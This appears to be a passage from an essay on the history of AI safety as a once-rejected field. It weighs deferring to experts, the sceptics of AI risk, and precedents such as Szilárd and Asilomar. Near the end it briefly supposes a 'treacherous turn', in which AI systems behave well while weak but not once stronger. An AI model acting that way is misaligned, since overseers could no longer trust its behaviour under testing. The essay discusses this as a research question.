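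Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two views are compatible, and at least a fifth of respondents held both. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, so the true level of concern could be lower.

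### Deferring to experts, and when not to

Deferring to experts can be reasonable even if they are sometimes wrong. Suppose that experts are right on 95 questions out of 100. A clever outsider notices 80 per cent of their mistakes, but also wrongly sees a mistake in 20 per cent of their correct answers. She will disagree with them 23 times and be right in only four of those cases. Even though she catches most of their mistakes, she should usually assume that she is the one who is wrong when she disagrees with them.

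In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when to trust established opinion, Yudkowsky argued that experts are much more reliable on some questions than on others. If a share price is obviously too low, anybody who notices can make money by buying, and the buying corrects the price. But many institutions offer no reward for correcting a mistake. The people who make a decision may not suffer from it, or nobody may be able to improve matters unless several other people change at the same time. Suppose experts are wrong on half the yes-or-no questions of this kind, and an outsider has an 80% chance of being right on each one, whether or not the experts are. In every hundred questions, the outsider will on average disagree with the experts on 50 and be right on 40 of those.

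AI risk before 2014 fits this description fairly well. A young researcher had little to gain from studying superintelligence and could lose her reputation. Those incentives could explain why researchers hadn't examined a real danger, but they could equally explain why nobody had refuted an imaginary one. The outsider also has to judge for herself which institutions are broken, and almost anyone with a rejected idea can find fault with the incentives of the people who rejected it.

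One of Yudkowsky's own examples is an idea he could test at home, but nobody could have tested his views on superintelligence that way in 2005. His wife had seasonal depression, and an ordinary light box had not helped. He found little sign that anyone had tried using much more light, so he filled their home with bright bulbs, and she got better. One patient's recovery is weak evidence about the treatment in general, but the experiment was cheap and would have failed quickly if he had been wrong.

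### Diagnosing the sceptics

Supporters of a rejected idea can easily stop answering their critics' arguments and start explaining what is wrong with the critics. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares doubts about AI risk with climate change denial and the tobacco industry's assurances that cigarettes were safe. He sorts the doubters into types. Some are not experts, and others are experts in the wrong subject, like someone who knows everything about cement but not where to put a building's emergency exits. Others are sceptics by profession, haven't read the literature, have met only weak versions of the argument, or have careers or investments that depend on AI.

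Some critics of AI safety research are outsiders, some build AI, some have read too little and some have money at stake. But excluding all of these people leaves hardly anyone who could count as a competent critic, because most of those who remain are AI safety researchers. Yampolskiy defines a sceptic as someone who doubts the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community", but people often join that community because they are worried about AI, so their agreement is not surprising.

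The comparison with climate change is also misleading. Climate scientists have measured the warming, and the people who deny it are mostly arguing against the specialists. In 2009 the specialists closest to the subject were themselves the doubters, and there was no superintelligent machine to study. Yampolskiy partly accepts this. He reserves "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing systems, and says "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about future ones, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test those systems yet.

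He is less careful about majority opinion. He counts the point that most AI researchers are not worried as one of the "biased objections", and replies that if every mathematician believed 2 + 2 = 5, they would still be wrong. That is true, but anyone can check that sum. People who can't check a claim rely on experts as the best evidence available, and they can do so without believing that scientists decide the truth by voting.

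Yampolskiy also writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and still see no scientific merit in it. Ben Garfinkel studied that literature closely and became much less worried. He is not a clear counterexample, because he still thought the problem deserved more money. But a supporter who dismissed his doubts as ignorance would have missed real gaps in the argument.

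### Szilárd and the chain reaction

In 2015 MIRI published two studies of earlier attempts to prevent disasters caused by new technology. Katja Grace, who wrote both, first asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell why preparing for AI looked unpromising to him. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, lists six features that came out of their conversation:

- The danger is unlike earlier problems.
- Few eminent scientists are worried.
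- The prediction depends on complicated reasoning.
- The work is useless if the danger isn't real.
- There is little feedback on whether the work is helping.
- People start at least fifteen years ahead.

If past efforts with these features had succeeded, AI safety would look less hopeless.

The physicist Leó Szilárd seemed a good candidate. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, and patented it the next year. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he had persuaded the British War Office by 1936 to keep the patent secret. He is a hero to people who worry about technology because he saw the danger early.

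Szilárd's patent shows how hard it is to recognise such a person at the time. He could not name an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and one of his main examples relied on pairs of neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. A physicist in 1935 would have had good reasons to ignore the patent. But when news of fission came in early 1939, Szilárd had already worked out what it might lead to.

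Szilárd also found a way to test his fear. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, he borrowed money, got a three-month guest appointment at Columbia University and worked with Walter Zinn to find out whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits. In March 1939 they found that it releases about two for every one absorbed. Those two can split two more atoms, which release four neutrons, and so on. If uranium had released fewer than one, the reaction would have died out, and Szilárd would have had to look elsewhere or give up.

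Enrico Fermi, who got the same result on another floor of the building, wanted to publish it. Szilárd later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a bomb, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the bomb would work and taking precautions. Early AI safety researchers and their critics had much the same disagreement about what caution required.

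Szilárd had less influence than the legend suggests. He persuaded many physicists to withhold sensitive results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published a paper that led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings, says that Szilárd probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have mattered little because Germany was far behind for other reasons. After he and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the American project to speed up later. MIRI noted that nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

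Szilárd is good evidence that an outsider can be right before the specialists, but much weaker evidence that being right early lets the outsider change what happens. Even he was only twelve years ahead of the first bomb, less than the fifteen years on Grace's list.

### Asilomar, where the worried scientists were wrong

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but he stopped after another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised the possible dangers. In 1974 a committee led by Berg asked biologists to suspend some experiments of this kind, and all of them complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar and agreed on safety rules.

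Grace found that the Asilomar effort resembled AI safety in some ways. The danger was fairly new, and people had to reason about it without much evidence and could not safely learn by trial and error. But it differed in the two ways that matter most for a rejected field. Leading molecular biologists ran it, and three of the five organisers won Nobel Prizes. The experiments they feared were already possible, and Grace found no sign that anyone there was preparing for dangers more than fifteen years away.

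The danger turned out to be almost non-existent. The biologists' precautions may still have been reasonable, since even a small chance of a terrible accident can justify them, and experts still disagree about whether the biologists should have known better. The biologists also made ordinary laboratory work safer, which was worthwhile anyway.

The episode partly supports people who preferred to wait. Grace found no evidence that anybody had foreseen the technique many years ahead, yet the biologists organised a pause and wrote their rules within about three years. However, nobody knows whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. In one of Grace's examples, organisms escape about once a month, and precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the number of stomach aches caused by a mild organism, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if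 the organism could destroy civilisation.

Asilomar also supports part of Yampolskiy's diagnosis. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work. An outsider should therefore trust AI researchers somewhat less when they say that AI research is safe. But the biologists who thought their experiments were safe were right, even though their reason for thinking so was biased.

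MIRI (2014) pointed to a less famous precedent that is closer to what it wanted to do, which is research on covert channels. These are hidden ways of leaking information through something not meant for communication. A program might, for example, send a signal by making a processor more or less busy. Researchers studied covert channels successfully decades before anybody saw one used in practice. The researchers had real computers to study, though, and MIRI said it did not know whether early work on AGI would be as productive.

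### Fields that grew and fields that did not

After leaving MIRI for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser studied how young fields grow. The histories in his *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) include one success by outsiders. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Doctors had largely left the subject alone, so theologians, philosophers and others called themselves bioethicists and became the experts whom courts and government commissions consulted. Muehlhauser thinks funders achieved much of this with only $10–20 million.

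The history of bioethics shows that a small group with modest funding can take over a subject that the obvious experts neglect, but not that the group's ideas are true. People still argue about whether the bioethicists made medicine better or worse, and a field can acquire professorships, journals and students even if its ideas are wrong.

Molecular nanotechnology is a more uncomfortable comparison. Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, and his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* also warned that self-replicating machines might spread out of control. Like the early AI safety researchers, he combined great hopes with a fear of catastrophe. But nanotechnology's advocates never built a lasting field around that fear. When the US government launched a national nanotechnology programme, it largely excluded Drexler and supported more feasible work in chemistry and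 materials science.

Muehlhauser suggests two reasons why Drexler's field stayed small, and he found the same two in cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them. Advocates in both fields went to the public before doing much technical work, and they were rude about scientists in neighbouring fields, who then helped keep them out. SIAI had started in a similar way, with popular essays and few technical papers, so one could conclude that AI safety survived because it became more academic and more polite.

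Muehlhauser is very uncertain about this explanation. Drexler's machines may be impossible, or far harder to build than he thought, and that alone could explain why so few scientists joined him. Neural networks, by contrast, began to work just as AI safety researchers were trying to make their field respectable. Without that progress, good manners and a base in Oxford might not have been enough to earn the field respect.

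Muehlhauser also examines neoliberalism, whose founders met in 1938, spent decades developing unfashionable economic ideas, and were ready when stagflation discredited their rivals in the 1970s. But he thinks the most important reason for their success may be that their policies suited big business and the rich, who could pay to promote them. A group asking a profitable industry to slow down should not expect the same help.

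### Advice for people with a rejected idea

The advice to publish the whole argument is fairly well supported. Karnofsky could not find out what AI researchers thought of SIAI's case until they had Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to criticize, and Garfinkel could identify the missing steps in Bostrom's argument because Bostrom had written down the rest. Muehlhauser's warning about popular attention complicates this advice a little, since Bostrom's book was both a careful argument and a popular success. Its publicity annoyed many AI researchers but also prompted discussion among them.

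Inviting the strongest critic also helps, at least when people have to listen. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation on why conservative legal groups in America were doing badly. He thought they depended too much on business and were neglecting the universities. Several foundations changed what they funded, and the groups that followed his advice did much better. Karnofsky's criticism of SIAI was similar, although SIAI had already begun to reform. Both critics had the attention of donors, unlike Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, whose objections few people read.

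Szilárd's work on uranium is a good model for finding the testable part of an idea. He could learn whether a bomb was plausible without building one. The difficulty is choosing a test that is relevant to the original worry, and the problems about cleaning robots may not be.

People with an unpopular theory should also say in advance what would change their minds. None of these histories shows that groups which do this succeed more often, so the argument for it is only logical. A neutron count could have shown that Szilárd was wrong. Someone who fears a treacherous turn can't offer as clear a test, because she expects weak machines to behave well even if stronger ones would not. But she could say which results from studying the inside of a neural network would reassure her. If no result would, more research can't settle the question for her.

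### The ideas nobody remembers

Most ideas that experts reject are never vindicated, but history books make this easy to forget. Suppose experts reject a thousand ideas, ten of which are right, and a stubborn group keeps working on each one. Fifty years later, the ten groups that were right are famous, and hardly anyone writes about the other 990, which were just as stubborn. A reader who knows only the famous groups will think that persistence usually succeeds, even though 99 per cent of the groups that persisted were wrong.

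Grace and Muehlhauser could not avoid this problem. Grace studied Szilárd and Asilomar because people already cited them as successes, and both looked less successful when she examined them closely. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled the AI risk field and partly because he could find helpful histories of them. Few people write histories of fields that were abandoned early. AI safety is a single case, so no matter how many of its predictions come true, it can't be used to estimate what proportion of rejected fields deserve more time.

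Paying for all thousand groups could still be sensible. If each group costs $1 million and the ten correct ideas are worth $200 million each, society spends $1 billion and gets back $2 billion, although nearly everyone has wasted their time. If each correct idea is worth only $50 million, society loses half of what it spent. The case for supporting a rejected idea therefore depends on whether it is cheap to pursue and would be valuable if right, and a group can honestly make that case while expecting to be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the failures do no harm. That is doubtful for AI safety, since the field may have helped to start the AI companies that its researchers now worry about.

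A list of rejected ideas that includes the failures would be better evidence. AI Impacts began collecting past efforts that resembled work on AI risk, intending to find out whether each had succeeded and, if not, why. So far, its page covers only how closely the cases resemble work on AI risk. Even a finished list would miss efforts that left no record. A fairer sample would start with every warning published in one year, say 1970, and follow each to the present.
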